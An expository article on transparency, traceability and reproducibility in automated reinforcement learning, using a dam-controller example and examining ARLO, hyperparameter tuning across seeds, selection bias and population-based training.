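# Transparency and traceability in automated reinforcement learning for non-experts

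## How a reinforcement-learning policy is made, and what a record of it must show

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer system by letting it act and rewarding the results. The training produces a policy, a rule that maps each situation to an action and usually takes the form of a neural network. Getting a good policy takes many technical decisions. Researchers and companies now build software that makes those decisions automatically, so that people with no training in machine learning can train a policy too. Mussi, Lombarda and colleagues (2022), who presented one such system in *ARLO*, warned that this kind of automation tends to make the training less transparent and the finished model harder to trace. The size of this effect depends on which decisions the software makes, what it records, and what a person can later do with the record.

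### A controller for a dam

*Gym4ReaL* (Salaorni, De Paola and colleagues, 2025) provides a simulator of a dam at the end of a lake, which illustrates the basic terms of RL. Every day, somebody has to decide how much water to release. Releasing too little leaves the towns downstream short of water or lets the lake overflow in a wet month, while releasing too much empties the lake by August.

The state is the information the controller receives before it acts. In the simulator it is four numbers: the water level, a moving average of past demand, and the sine and cosine of the time of year, which place 31 December next to 1 January. The action is a single number, the amount of water to release. The reward is a score for that release, and the reward function is the formula that calculates it. Here the formula adds up five terms. Three favour meeting demand, avoiding overflow and not running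 out of water. The other two, weighted by λ₁ and λ₂, penalise releases that are physically impossible and releases above the day's demand.

One day's reward is a poor guide, because water released in May is missing in July. RL therefore works with the return, the sum of all rewards from a given day t onward, in which a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks the later ones:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + γ³rₜ₊₃ + …

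Because weather and demand vary, training aims to maximize the expected return, which is the average of this sum over possible futures. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) explains that setting the discount factor γ to 1 − 1/T amounts to planning for roughly the next T steps. With daily steps, 0.9 means about ten days and 0.99 about a hundred. The penalty for a flood 90 days away keeps about 40% of its weight at 0.99 and less than 0.01% at 0.9. An operator worried about the spring snowmelt would care which value was used, but she could not tell from the name "discount factor" that it affects how far ahead the policy plans.

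The network starts with random weights. The simulator runs through some days, the algorithm adjusts the weights slightly towards releases that led to higher returns, and these two steps repeat. Salaorni and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how much a policy can change in one update. Over 13 simulated test years, their policy earned a higher average return than four simple rules and was much better at avoiding overflows. The rules were crude (one released a random amount, another always the maximum), so the test is weak evidence of how the policy would compare with an experienced dam operator.

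### The choices behind a policy

At least eight choices stand behind a controller like this one.

| Choice | At the dam | What a record must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator or data | A model of the lake, or years of logged levels and releases | The simulator's version and parameters, or the exact dataset |
| Features | Level, season, recent demand, recent inflows | The inputs to the policy and the code that computes them |
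| Reward function | Penalties for floods and shortages | The full formula or program, with every weight |
| Algorithm | PPO or one of its rivals | The algorithm and the version of the code |
| Hyperparameters (settings fixed outside the learning itself) | Discount factor, learning rate, network size | Every value, including defaults that nobody touched |
| Seed | The number that starts the random generator | The seed of every component that uses chance |
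| Stopping point | How many simulated years of training | The step at which training ended, and why |
| Selection | Which trained candidate goes to the dam | All the candidates, their scores, and the test that ranked them |

Some of these, such as the features, matter more than they appear to. Mussi and colleagues also used a dam as a test case, but their controller received the lake level and the last 30 daily inflows, with no moving average of demand. Neither design is wrong, but a controller without inflow data cannot respond to a week of heavy rain in the hills until the lake starts to rise.

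A high weight λ₂ discourages releases above the day's demand, even though an operator may want such a release before a storm to make room in the lake. Salaorni and colleagues class the weight as a hyperparameter, which is formally correct, but it means that a trade-off between flooding and water shortages is recorded in the same file as the learning rate. Murphy calls the general problem reward hacking, where a policy can maximise a badly specified reward without doing what the user wanted. If the record omits the weights, nobody can establish after a flood whether the training failed or whether it produced a policy that maximised a badly specified reward.

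The last two rows matter because the ranking of candidates can change during training. Jin, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *FARL*, followed three candidates on a small grid puzzle in which the policy has to fetch a key, open a door and leave. One candidate succeeded in 79.9% of episodes after 75,000 training steps, but in 5.2% after 300,000. Another began at 8.0%, reached 99.5% by 150,000 steps and stayed close to that. Anyone who picked the best candidate at 75,000 steps would have kept the first one. A reader cannot tell why a candidate won from a record that gives its settings but not when the candidates were compared.

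### Why RL leaves more to record than supervised learning

In supervised learning, a model trains on examples with known answers. For example, a model might learn to predict tomorrow's inflow from past rainfall. The rainfall records exist before training starts and don't change with the model's predictions, so archiving the file is enough to preserve the data.

At the dam, today's release determines tomorrow's lake level, and so what the policy learns from next. Parker-Holder, Rajan and colleagues (2022) write in *Automated Reinforcement Learning (AutoRL)* that an RL system "constantly (re-)generates its own training data". Suppose a heavy flood penalty early in training pushes the policy towards keeping the lake low. The simulator then rarely produces a nearly full lake, so the policy gets little practice managing one. Lowering the penalty halfway through does not bring back the missing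 experience. Two runs can therefore finish with identical settings and still yield different controllers because of what happened early in training.

The record therefore has to cover the reward, data, algorithm and settings in force at each point in the run, not only the final settings. Parker-Holder and colleagues add that the best hyperparameter values may shift a lot during training and that automated methods often adjust them along the way, so a recorded learning rate of 0.0003 may apply only to the end of the run. Checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model from which training can resume, help to document the earlier stages. Keeping the exact code also helps, because different implementations of the same algorithm have produced markedly different results, according to the same survey.

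Offline RL, which trains on a fixed dataset, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Someone's earlier decisions produced that dataset, and Mussi and colleagues point out that the outcome depends heavily on how well the dataset covers the possibilities. For example, if operators never let the lake fill up, their log contains no data on a full lake.

### What AutoML and AutoRL automate, and for whom

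Automated machine learning (AutoML) is software that chooses the steps and settings of machine learning. It typically handles data preparation, model choice and hyperparameter tuning. *From Intent to AI Pipelines* (2026) describes its purpose as lowering the expertise that users need. Mussi and colleagues say the intended result is that the non-expert can treat the complete process as a black box.

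Automated reinforcement learning (AutoRL) does the same for RL, where there are more decisions to automate. In *Automated Reinforcement Learning*, Refaei Afshar, Vanschoren and colleagues (2022) include defining the states, actions and rewards among these decisions. They have in mind fields such as logistics and manufacturing, where people know their problem well but may know little about RL. The dam operator is a non-expert in this sense, because she understands the lake but could not choose the training settings or check someone else's choice.

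Parker-Holder and colleagues describe AutoRL as two nested loops. The inner loop is ordinary training, which adjusts the network's weights θ to maximise the expected return J(θ; ζ), where ζ stands for whatever the designer left open, from one hyperparameter to an entire algorithm. The outer loop tries different values of ζ and keeps the one whose trained policy θ* gets the best score f(ζ, θ*). This score can differ from the training reward. For example, a pipeline could train on the five-term formula and then rank the candidates by flood days alone, so the record would need to include both the formula and the ranking criterion. The winner is usually the best of a limited number of trials, and Refaei Afshar and colleagues caution that it may have won because of a lucky random seed.

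Automation now covers nearly everything in the table. In Jin and colleagues' system, a large language model agent writes the programs that compute the observations and the reward, and picks the algorithm, the hyperparameters, the exploration method and the length of training. The user supplies a task description, a working environment, a fixed way of scoring the outcome, and a budget. On a difficult simulated task where a robot hand has to move an object, the resulting policy succeeded 97.1% of the time, against 1.0% for PPO with the benchmark's own design. Each policy trained for 5 million steps and the whole search used about 408 million, so a log of the winning run alone would cover little more than 1% of the training that led to it. The system also keeps a memory of tests and their conditions, including failures, but Jin and colleagues designed it to guide the next experiment, and a reader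 who hasn't studied RL may get little from it.

### Transparency, traceability, reproducibility and audit

Transparency is how far a person can see and understand the choices that the pipeline made. Traceability is whether someone can link a given policy to the exact data, code, settings and events that produced it. Suppose the operator's pipeline logs every setting, every seed and each version of the reward program. An engineer could use that log to trace how the installed controller was made. The operator could read "γ = 0.9" in the same file and have no idea that the training gave almost no weight to the snowmelt, so the run would be fully traceable but still opaque to her. A vendor, on the other hand, may explain the controller's priorities to her clearly but keep no files, in which case she understands the controller but nobody can trace it.

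Official definitions tend to merge transparency and traceability. *FUTURE-AI* (2021), a set of guidelines for medical imaging, reports that the European Union's expert group on AI treated traceability as one component of transparency, alongside explainability and openness about a system's limits. *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022) says that traceable documentation should be "accessible and easily understood". The operator's log would fail that test. Merging the ideas has some merit, since a record that nobody affected can read protects few people. But the narrower sense of traceability helps distinguish a missing link, which needs better logging, from an unreadable log, which needs explanation.

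Provenance is the record of what an artefact was made from, how, and by whom. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) distinguishes it from traceability, which concerns how things relate to one another. For a controller now running at a dam, provenance could include a note that the inflow data came from an upstream gauge and that a contractor filled the gaps for one bad winter. Traceability also requires a link from that dataset to the controller.

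A training procedure is reproducible if repeating it gives the same policy, or one that performs and behaves similarly. An engineer who reruns the operator's pipeline might get an identical network, or a different one under which the valley floods just as rarely. The second result meets a looser standard but is often the more realistic aim. Neither result proves where the installed controller came from, because the file on the dam's computer could have another origin even if the pipeline produces good policies.

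An audit is a check, by someone other than the builder, of claims about a policy or how it was made. For example, an inspector might match the installed file against the log and test it on the worst flood in the archive. An inspector who only asks the vendor whether the controller is safe has much less evidence. Azarang notes that auditing standards rank inquiry as weak evidence, to be combined with inspection or with redoing the work, and treat undocumented work as not done.

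### Five questions

Five questions follow for any automated pipeline:

1. **What did the pipeline choose automatically?** The answer also shows which decisions remained with the user, such as how to score the outcome.
2. **Does the record contain those choices?** Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, observe that the usual tracking tools log hyperparameters, datasets, code versions and results, but often leave out who approved a change and for what reason.
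3. **Can the user understand the record?** People who receive an automatically generated pipeline still need to know what it did and whether the result is valid for their task, as *Designing Accessible and Rigorous ML Experiments* (2026) argues.
4. **Can someone repeat the run?** This takes the simulator or data, the code and the seeds, and also access to the computing service if the pipeline runs on one.
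5. **Can someone tie the deployed policy to the record?** A name such as "dam-controller-v3" is weak evidence, because people can replace the file and keep the name. A digest, a short code computed from the file's contents, changes whenever the file does.

Current practice looks weak at tying a deployed system to its record. Azarang describes a software pipeline in which the identity field was empty in all fourteen test records, and the one remaining identifier was the same for two different releases. In a survey of 47 delivery platforms, he found none whose default record includes a digest of everything that shapes an AI system's behaviour, such as the model version, instructions and runtime settings. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine companies that offer their own models and seven that host other people's. None published enough for an outsider to verify that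 the model in service was the one in the documentation. These findings concern software delivery and commercial AI models, so they apply to RL controllers only by analogy. An operator who has the controller's file can compute its digest herself in a second, but if she rents the controller as an online service, she depends on what the provider chooses to publish.

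## ARLO: a pipeline that chooses features, algorithm and settings

Mussi and colleagues developed ARLO, an open-source Python library, at the Politecnico di Milano. They presented it in 2022 and published a longer journal version in 2023. Their warning about transparency and traceability comes at the end of the article that describes how they automated RL. The article includes an appendix of settings, and the code is public, so readers can check the warning against the system that prompted it.

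### From raw data to a scored policy

ARLO divides the work into stages, each passing its results to the next. Suppose the dam operator has a simulator and wants to train a controller offline, from a fixed dataset. The data generation stage runs the simulator and logs what happens, either with random releases or with an exploration method that targets rarely visited situations. Data preparation cleans the log, for example by filling a missing reading with the average. Feature engineering determines what information the policy receives, policy generation trains the policy, and policy evaluation tests it and returns a score. An operator with her own logs can skip the first stage. If the algorithm learns online, by interacting with the simulator throughout training, the pipeline starts at feature engineering.

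In ARLO's design, feature engineering may include reward shaping, which alters the reward function, not just the inputs, to speed up learning. For example, a simulator that penalises only actual floods gives the algorithm little guidance until one happens, so a shaped reward might add a small penalty as the lake approaches its limit. Refaei Afshar and colleagues note that some forms of shaping leave the best policy unchanged, but that badly specified shaping alters the task. An operator who wrote the original reward would therefore want to know whether the policy was trained on her version. Mussi and colleagues list no implemented method that shapes the reward, so the problem doesn't arise in their experiments, but anyone who extends the library could introduce it.

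### What the person decides and what the software decides

Mussi and colleagues use the word "unit" for the procedure that carries out a stage. In a fixed unit, a person has chosen both the algorithm A and its hyperparameters h. In a tunable unit, a person chooses the algorithm and a range H of permitted settings, and a search program called a tuner looks for the settings with the highest score ℓ. An automatic unit contains several tunable units, numbered 1 to k. It tunes each of them and keeps the best result. This gives two nested optimisation problems:

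h*ⱼ ∈ arg max ℓⱼ(Aⱼ, h), over all h in Hⱼ

j* ∈ arg max ℓ(Aⱼ, h*ⱼ), over j = 1, …, k

The first line finds the best settings h*ⱼ for each algorithm Aⱼ, and the second compares the tuned algorithms and selects the best one, j*. A person therefore doesn't have to choose either the settings or the algorithm.

In *Auto-WEKA*, Thornton, Hutter and colleagues (2012) named the problem of choosing both an algorithm and its settings "combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimisation", or CASH. They had observed that many users pick an algorithm by reputation and leave its settings at the defaults. They treated the choice of algorithm as another hyperparameter, at the root of a tree, so that an algorithm's settings matter only when that algorithm is selected. Their tool searched 39 classification algorithms and scored each candidate by its errors on held-out parts of a fixed dataset.

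ARLO's version allows the inner score ℓⱼ to differ from the outer score ℓ. The two steps have the same solution as one joint search if the scores are the same, but otherwise the first step can discard the candidate that would have scored best in the second. For example, a tuner might keep the settings with the highest average return for each algorithm, and the automatic unit might then rank the algorithms by flood days. Settings with a slightly lower return but no floods would already have been discarded.

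| Unit | A person chooses | The software chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | The algorithm and every setting | Nothing |
| Tunable | The algorithm, the ranges, the tuner and the score | The settings |
| Automatic | A list of algorithms, with ranges, tuners and scores | The algorithm and its settings |

Policy evaluation always uses a fixed unit, so a person still decides how to score the final policy. Data preparation has no general automatic unit either, because it is hard to define one score that suits every kind of data.

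The remaining decisions may still be hard for a non-expert. Somebody has to specify that a learning rate may lie between 0.00001 and 0.01, and the dam operator would probably accept whatever range came with the library. Mussi and colleagues say only that they chose "reasonable" ranges, wide enough to contain good solutions and narrow enough to limit computing time. The tuner also has its own settings. Mussi and colleagues use a genetic algorithm, which produces each generation of candidates from the previous one. It keeps the best candidate unchanged and fills each remaining place with the best of three randomly chosen candidates. Each setting then has a 50% chance of mutating, which for a continuous number means a change of up to 20% in either direction.

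### Two simulated control tasks

The first experiment used a linear quadratic Gaussian regulator, a standard control problem in which the controller loses points for letting a noisy system drift from zero and for the effort of correcting the drift. Engineers can calculate the best possible controller for this problem, and its average score of −7.2 is the limit to compare with (scores closer to zero are better). The learning algorithm was soft actor-critic (SAC), and the tuner ran for 50 generations of 20 candidates, or about 1,000 training runs per search.

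The second experiment, HalfCheetah, trains a simulated two-legged robot to run, and higher scores are better. The tuner searched for settings for deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an algorithm known to be hard to tune. Mussi and colleagues repeated each search with three seeds.

| Task | Seed | Default settings | Tuned settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear control (optimum −7.2) | First | −59.0 | −8.6 |
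| | Second | −67.4 | −8.2 |
| | Third | −52.4 | −8.7 |
| HalfCheetah | First | 1,158 | 3,407 |
| | Second | 851 | 4,625 |
| | Third | 956 | 3,077 |

In the linear task, the default settings incurred seven to nine times the penalty of the optimal controller. (Mussi and colleagues write "≈ 5 times worse" in the text, which doesn't match their table.) The tuned settings came within 14% to 21% of the optimum. Tuning therefore benefits non-experts, who would otherwise probably use the defaults.

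There is less evidence that the choice of tuner mattered. The genetic algorithm scored −8.5, a Bayesian method that uses earlier results to propose new settings scored −8.6, and random search scored −9.5. Each score is an average over 100 episodes whose scores varied by almost 5 points, so each average is uncertain by about 0.5. The first two tuners are indistinguishable on these scores, and random search may or may not be worse.

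Mussi and colleagues then let an automatic unit choose between SAC and PPO, and the score improved to −7.4, almost the optimum. However, they don't say in the article which algorithm the unit chose, and their appendix lists ranges for SAC but none for PPO.

In HalfCheetah, the best tuned policy scored 50% more than the worst, although only the seed differed. Noise in the final test doesn't fully explain the gap, since the scores of these two policies varied by only about 100 points between episodes. Someone who ran the pipeline once would get a single policy, with no sign that another seed could produce a much better or worse one. Mussi and colleagues publish the three seeds (2, 42 and 2022), so others can try to repeat the searches, but a single HalfCheetah search took about 125 hours on a 16-core computer.

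They also plot the values the tuner tried for four of the settings over the 50 generations. The two learning rates and the number of steps between updates soon cluster around particular values, while the fourth setting, the number of steps, keeps varying until the end. This history, which people rarely keep when they tune by hand, lets an expert see which settings strongly influenced the score.

### What survives of the dam controller

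The third experiment was the dam task, which used a model of a real alpine lake. Each day, the controller chose one of eight amounts of water to release, based on the lake level and the last 30 daily inflows. The pipeline collected 10,800 daily samples by making random releases over 30 simulated periods of 360 days.

The pipeline automated only the choice of inputs. It used forward selection, which adds inputs one at a time according to their mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The controller was then trained using fitted Q-iteration (FQI) with hand-tuned settings. FQI repeatedly fits a model, here an ensemble of 100 decision trees, to predict the long-term return of each possible release. Selecting inputs clearly improved the controller's average return, from −1,650 with all the inputs to −1,225, with about two hours of computing.

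In another run, the pipeline also chose between two kinds of tree model and tuned their settings. This took 16 hours and raised the return to −1,048. Mussi and colleagues call this an improvement of about 20%, though it is 14% by their figures, and they acknowledge that they haven't shown it to be statistically significant.

Suppose the operator had ordered the −1,225 controller. She would receive a policy that turns her readings into one of eight releases, and an estimate of its performance. The estimate shows that this controller beat the one with all the inputs, but not whether it did so through fewer floods or fewer water shortages. To find that out, she would need the reward formula. For a similar reservoir task, Tirinzoni, Sessa and colleagues (2018), in *Importance Weighted Transfer of Samples in Reinforcement Learning*, used

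R = −α · max(0, s − f) − β · (max(0, d − a))²

where s is the water in storage, f the flooding threshold, d the demand and a the release. The first term grows in proportion to the excess water, but the second grows with the square of the shortage, so a shortage twice as large costs four times as much. The weights α and β determine how many units of shortage are worth one of flooding.

Mussi and colleagues describe the aims of their own reward but give no formula or weights. The table compares what a complete record would contain with what their article and appendix provide.

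| A complete record would hold | The article and appendix provide |
|---|---|
| The simulator, its version and parameters | A reference to an earlier paper |
| The dataset | Its size and the use of random releases |
| The samples each candidate trained on | A note that each received its own random resample |
| The inputs kept | Neither their names nor their number |
| The reward formula and weights | The two aims, avoiding floods and meeting demand |
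| The score that guided the choice of inputs | Mutual information in the main text, expected return in the appendix |
| The algorithm and settings, first run | FQI with its main settings, and a discount factor of 0.999 |
| The algorithm and settings, second run | Both candidate models and their ranges, but not the winner |
| The seeds | None for the dam |
| The software | Python, twelve libraries with version numbers, and a link to the script |
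| A digest of the finished policy | None |

Some of this is useful. The discount factor, for example, shows that a flood 90 days away keeps 91% of its weight, which would reassure an operator worried about snowmelt.

The missing list of inputs is more serious, because choosing them was the point of the experiment. If the inflow gauge fails for two days, the operator cannot tell whether or when the gap will affect the releases, because that depends on which of the last 30 days' inflows the policy uses. It is also unclear whether the policy has to use the lake level. Mussi and colleagues write that the stage selects among the inflows, but their appendix allows from 1 to 31 inputs, and the 31 include the lake level.

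Mussi and colleagues explain in the library's README that ARLO can save and reload all its objects, and that running the experiments only requires specifying an output folder. A rerun should therefore produce a list of inputs, but without a seed for the dam experiment, that list could differ from the original. The article's links lead to the repository's main branch, which can change, instead of a fixed version. According to an index of public repositories, the code last changed in June 2022, nine months before the journal article appeared, so an auditor would have to confirm that it matches the later experiments.

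*Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026) contains a stricter checklist, which includes who performed each preprocessing step and when, and who collected the data and how. When software selects the inputs, there is no single person to name, but a record could still give the program's version and the person who set the range it selects from.

### How far the evidence supports the warning

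Mussi and colleagues warn about transparency and traceability, and add that hiding the underlying principles could lead people to misuse RL and get results they did not expect. Their experiments compare scores and computing times but don't measure any of these effects. They report no test in which a non-expert used ARLO, anyone compared its records with an expert's notes, or anyone tried to trace a finished policy.

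The dam example gives the traceability claim some support, but automation isn't the only cause of the missing details. The software must have had the list of inputs, because the policy could not run without it, and someone writing up a hand-designed controller might also have left it out. The reward weights, which people chose, are missing too.

In the appendix, Mussi and colleagues print the values of settings that people chose, such as those for FQI in the first dam run. For settings the software chose, they mostly print the ranges it searched, though the HalfCheetah chart marks the best value found for four settings. Automation seems to have changed what the developers considered worth reporting, because the article is about the search rather than the settings it selected. Traceability could plausibly suffer this way even when the software loses no information, though one article can't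 show how common this is.

Better files would not answer the transparency claim as easily. Suppose the pipeline had reported that it kept the inflows from one, two and nine days ago. The operator could compare the list with what she knows about the valley, and might object that glacier meltwater takes four days to arrive. But if she asked why the pipeline had dropped day four, the available explanation would be a mutual information score calculated from random releases. An engineer who had picked the inputs by hand might be able to explain the choice in terms of snow and rivers.

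The HalfCheetah results show how misuse could happen, because a user who trusts a single run may get a much weaker policy than the published best. Users of AutoML tools have complained that they cannot see enough of what the software does, but the ARLO experiments provide no evidence that RL users have the same complaint.

### Could automation improve the record?

Automation should arguably make policies easier to trace, because a program can log every choice it makes and people who tune by hand rarely do. Bergstra, Yamins and Cox (2012) made an early version of this argument for image recognition in *Making a Science of Model Search*. They argued that hand-tuning often depends on experience and intuition that are hard to describe, so readers cannot tell whether a new method is better or just better tuned. Their system stores every configuration it tries in a database, together with its score,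 and other researchers can rerun the search. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) likewise attributes the poor reproducibility of manual search to the difficulty of tracking the user's steps.

By this standard, ARLO could do much better than a person. Few experts would write down 1,000 attempts at tuning SAC, but an automated tuner has to handle the settings and score of each one anyway. Refaei Afshar and colleagues expect automated configuration to improve reproducibility, but warn that automatically generated rewards and representations can make a system harder to interpret and audit. These views are compatible because an engineer can repeat a search without understanding why its result behaves as it does.

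The argument assumes that the software keeps the information, which often depends on the user. According to ARLO's *Introduction* (2022), the library can draw heatmaps showing how pairs of settings affect performance, but only if the user requests them. A non-expert may not know to do so. *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* (2025) describes provenance as underused in machine learning generally, because recording it takes effort and computing resources and companies with short-term goals often don't see its value immediately.

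Storage space, at least, is a poor reason not to keep a search history. *Candidate-Fate Accounting for Transparent Sensor Diagnostic Pipeline Search* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a ledger built for software that searches for ways to detect faults in machine bearings. The ledger identifies each candidate by a digest of its steps and settings, and assigns it exactly one outcome, such as evaluated, invalid, or skipped to save computing time. A final check confirms that the outcomes add up to the number of candidates. On one dataset, the search generated about 50 candidates and trained only 8, so a conventional report of trained models would have omitted more than 40. The complete ledger took less than 40 kilobytes per run.

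ARLO's genetic tuner trains every candidate in each generation, so it would leave fewer gaps of this kind. The larger gap is the candidates that the search could never generate. If the best learning rate for a task lies outside the permitted range, even a perfect log of 1,000 attempts will not reveal it. A log also leaves out the decisions people make about the search, unless they write them down along with their reasons. Bergstra and colleagues, for example, chose their tuner's own settings by hand after watching how it performed on one of their datasets, and admitted that this was "something of a departure from the spirit of this research".

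Software can also record reasons in a log, but those reasons need checking. *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) describes an automated research loop that saves every attempt, including discarded and failed ones, in a history that only allows additions. Anyone can return to an earlier attempt and rerun its analysis. But the AI agent itself labels each attempt as accepted or discarded, and the researchers include these labels for reproducibility, not as a main result. An auditor could use such a log to see what the agent tried and in what order, but would need to rerun the comparison to check whether the agent was right to discard a candidate.

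## Automatic tuning experiments: why the same search yields different policies

ARLO's three HalfCheetah searches differed only in their seeds but produced policies of very different quality. RL researchers had known about this problem for years. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, documented it for the algorithms DDPG, PPO, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) and the related method ACKTR. In one experiment, they trained TRPO on HalfCheetah ten times with identical settings but different seeds, then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two average learning curves were so far apart that a standard statistical test would have led a reader to think they came from different algorithms (p = 0.0016).

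There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, so the experiment shows that such a gap can occur but not how often. Small samples were normal at the time. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep RL paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer.

Henderson and colleagues also ran three public implementations of TRPO on HalfCheetah with the same settings and got average scores of 1,939, 834 and 205. Because of such gaps, they advised researchers to publish their code, every setting and how they evaluated the policy. Automatic tuning makes the problem harder because the software uses such noisy scores to decide which candidate to keep.

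### Tuning seeds and test seeds

Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, studied how reliable the results of automatic tuning are. They first varied individual settings of PPO, SAC and DQN (an algorithm for tasks with a fixed list of possible actions), using five seeds for each value. The worst value of a setting scored within one standard deviation of the best in only 7 of 126 cases. A non-expert therefore can't safely assume that an unfamiliar setting is unimportant.

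They then compared three tuners, each with a computing budget equal to ten full training runs:

- Random search draws configurations at random, trains each one fully and keeps the best.
- DEHB gives many configurations a short run, continues the promising ones for longer, and combines good configurations into new ones.
- PB2 is a version of population-based training, which changes the settings while training is under way.

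After each search, Eimer and colleagues tested the winning configuration on seeds the search had not used. The table gives results for PPO on Acrobot, a task in which a two-jointed arm must swing its tip above a line. The score is the number of steps this takes, up to a limit of 500, so lower is better.

| Tuner | Seeds per candidate | Score during tuning | Score on new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 1 | 78 | 137 |
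| | 3 | 88 | 99 |
| | 5 | 89 | 117 |
| DEHB | 1 | 71 | 341 |
| | 3 | 76 | 381 |
| | 5 | 79 | 465 |
| PB2 | 1 | 305 | 354 |
| | 3 | 301 | 411 |
| | 5 | 229 | 472 |

DEHB had the best tuning scores, but random search did far better on new seeds. Using more seeds per candidate did not reliably help. Eimer and colleagues suggest that averaging over many seeds makes the search harder.

Their second experiment used harder tasks, five tuning seeds and ten test seeds, and repeated each search three times. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot for which higher scores are better, they increased random search from 16 runs to 64. The score on the tuning seeds rose from 2,515 to 6,344, while the score on the test seeds fell from 5,165 to 669. Three searches are too few to measure that drop precisely, but a user who saw only the tuning scores would have believed that the extra runs had helped.

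Tuning can also work well. On HalfCheetah, DEHB with 64 runs scored 8,202 during tuning and 8,039 on new seeds, compared with 6,904 for the published hand-tuned settings. On three video games, it roughly matched settings that experts had found with 810 runs. But a non-expert can't distinguish the HalfCheetah search from the Ant search by the tuning score alone.

### Why the best score is usually too high

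Part of the gap comes from selection bias. Imagine that a tuner tries 1,000 configurations that are all equally good, with a true average score of 3,000. It trains each one once, and chance moves each score up or down by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 100 points. The tuner then reports the highest score. For n independent candidates, the expected value of that score is

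E[best score] = μ + σ · mₙ

where μ is the true average, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and mₙ is a number that grows slowly with n. For 1,000 candidates it is about 3.24, so the winner scores about 3,324 on average, even though its settings are no better than the others.

| Candidates | Expected overstatement, one seed each | Expected overstatement, five seeds each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
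| 10 | 154 | 69 |
| 100 | 251 | 112 |
| 1,000 | 324 | 145 |

Averaging over five seeds reduces the noise by a factor of √5 but takes five times as much computation. In practice, some configurations really are better than others, so part of the winner's lead is usually real and the bias is smaller than in this example.

If a record contains only a configuration's settings, seed and score of 3,324, a reader cannot tell whether the score came from a single training run or was the best of 1,000 candidates. It would be an unbiased estimate in the first case, but is probably hundreds of points too high in the second. The record should therefore include the number of trials. It should also include the tuning seeds, because an auditor who unknowingly reuses the winning seed may get the same lucky score and take it as confirmation.

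The bias affects the user differently depending on whether the luck came from training or from the test. Some seeds produce better networks, and a saved network of this kind is as good as its score. But if the dam operator retrains the controller after replacing a sensor, the new one may be ordinary. If the luck came from the test, for example because the simulated years happened to be mild, the controller performs below its score from the day it is installed. An auditor can tell the two apart by testing the saved network on new weather and by retraining the controller with new seeds. The first check is possible only if someone kept the network.

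However, selection bias is too small to explain DEHB's result on Acrobot. If each training run either succeeds in about 80 steps or fails at 500, an average of 465 means that about one run in twelve succeeds. Five successes in a row would then happen about four times in a million, and a search equivalent to ten full runs tries far too few candidates to make that likely. Eimer and colleagues attribute the gap to overfitting to the tuning seeds, but something else probably differed between tuning and testing. Their results show that the tuning score was misleading but do not identify the cause.

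### What the tuning record should contain

Eimer and colleagues recommend at least five tuning seeds and a separate set of test seeds. Their checklist of 17 items for researchers to publish includes the range searched for every setting, the tuner and its budget, the score it optimised, both lists of seeds, the final configuration, the tuning and training code, the exact software environment, and the hardware. MIT's AutoResearch, a system run by AI agents, similarly tests proposed changes on fresh seeds before accepting them.

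Their own paper shows why such a list is useful and how easily details can be reported inconsistently. For the harder tasks, it gives the seeds (0 to 4 for tuning, 5 to 14 for testing) and the exact version of the code they started from. For the Acrobot experiment, the number of test seeds is five in the text but ten in the table.

The checklist would have filled several gaps in the record of ARLO's dam controller, but it covers only the search budget, not the number of candidates compared. DEHB can compare ten configurations with the compute of one full run by giving each a tenth of the training, so a budget of ten full runs may include dozens of comparisons. The checklist also omits the losing candidates' scores and the trained policy. This makes sense for research papers, which compare algorithms and rarely reuse a particular network, but the dam operator will use the trained network itself.

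Even a complete list of settings may explain little about why a policy works. On Acrobot, the three tuners produced very different configurations. DEHB set the entropy coefficient, which controls how strongly training encourages varied actions, to 0.21, while random search set it to 0.01. PB2's winning configuration used a learning rate that started at 0.005 and later dropped to 0.000003. Eimer and colleagues suggest that some settings may not matter on this task and that others may compensate for each other, but they say only further experiments could distinguish between these explanations.

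### Population-based training and its family tree

Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced the method behind PB2. Ordinary tuners train a candidate, score it and start again with new settings. Population-based training does the tuning within a single round of training:

1. Start several runs in parallel, each with its own random weights and settings.
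2. Train each run for a while and score it.
3. If a run is among the worst 20%, replace its weights and settings with those of a run from the best 20%.
4. Change the copied settings slightly, for example by multiplying each one by 0.8 or 1.2 at random.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until training ends, then keep the network with the highest score.

Jaderberg and colleagues used 10 to 80 parallel runs for RL. On a set of 3D navigation and memory tasks, their method averaged 106% of human performance, compared with 93% for random search with the same number of runs.

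The following example has four runs and one setting, the learning rate (in units of 0.0001). Each cell gives the learning rate and then the score at the end of that period. After each of the first two periods, the worst run copies the best one and multiplies its learning rate by 0.8.

| Run | First million steps | Second million steps | Third million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 → score 20 | 1.00 → score 30 | Copy of D: 2.56 → score 90 |
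| B | 2.00 → score 35 | 2.00 → score 55 | 2.00 → score 70 |
| C | 4.00 → score 50 | 4.00 → score 60 | 4.00 → score 65 |
| D | 8.00 → score 10 | Copy of C: 3.20 → score 70 | 3.20 → score 80 |

Run A wins, and its network has this line of ancestors:

C (learning rate 4.00) → D (3.20) → A (2.56)

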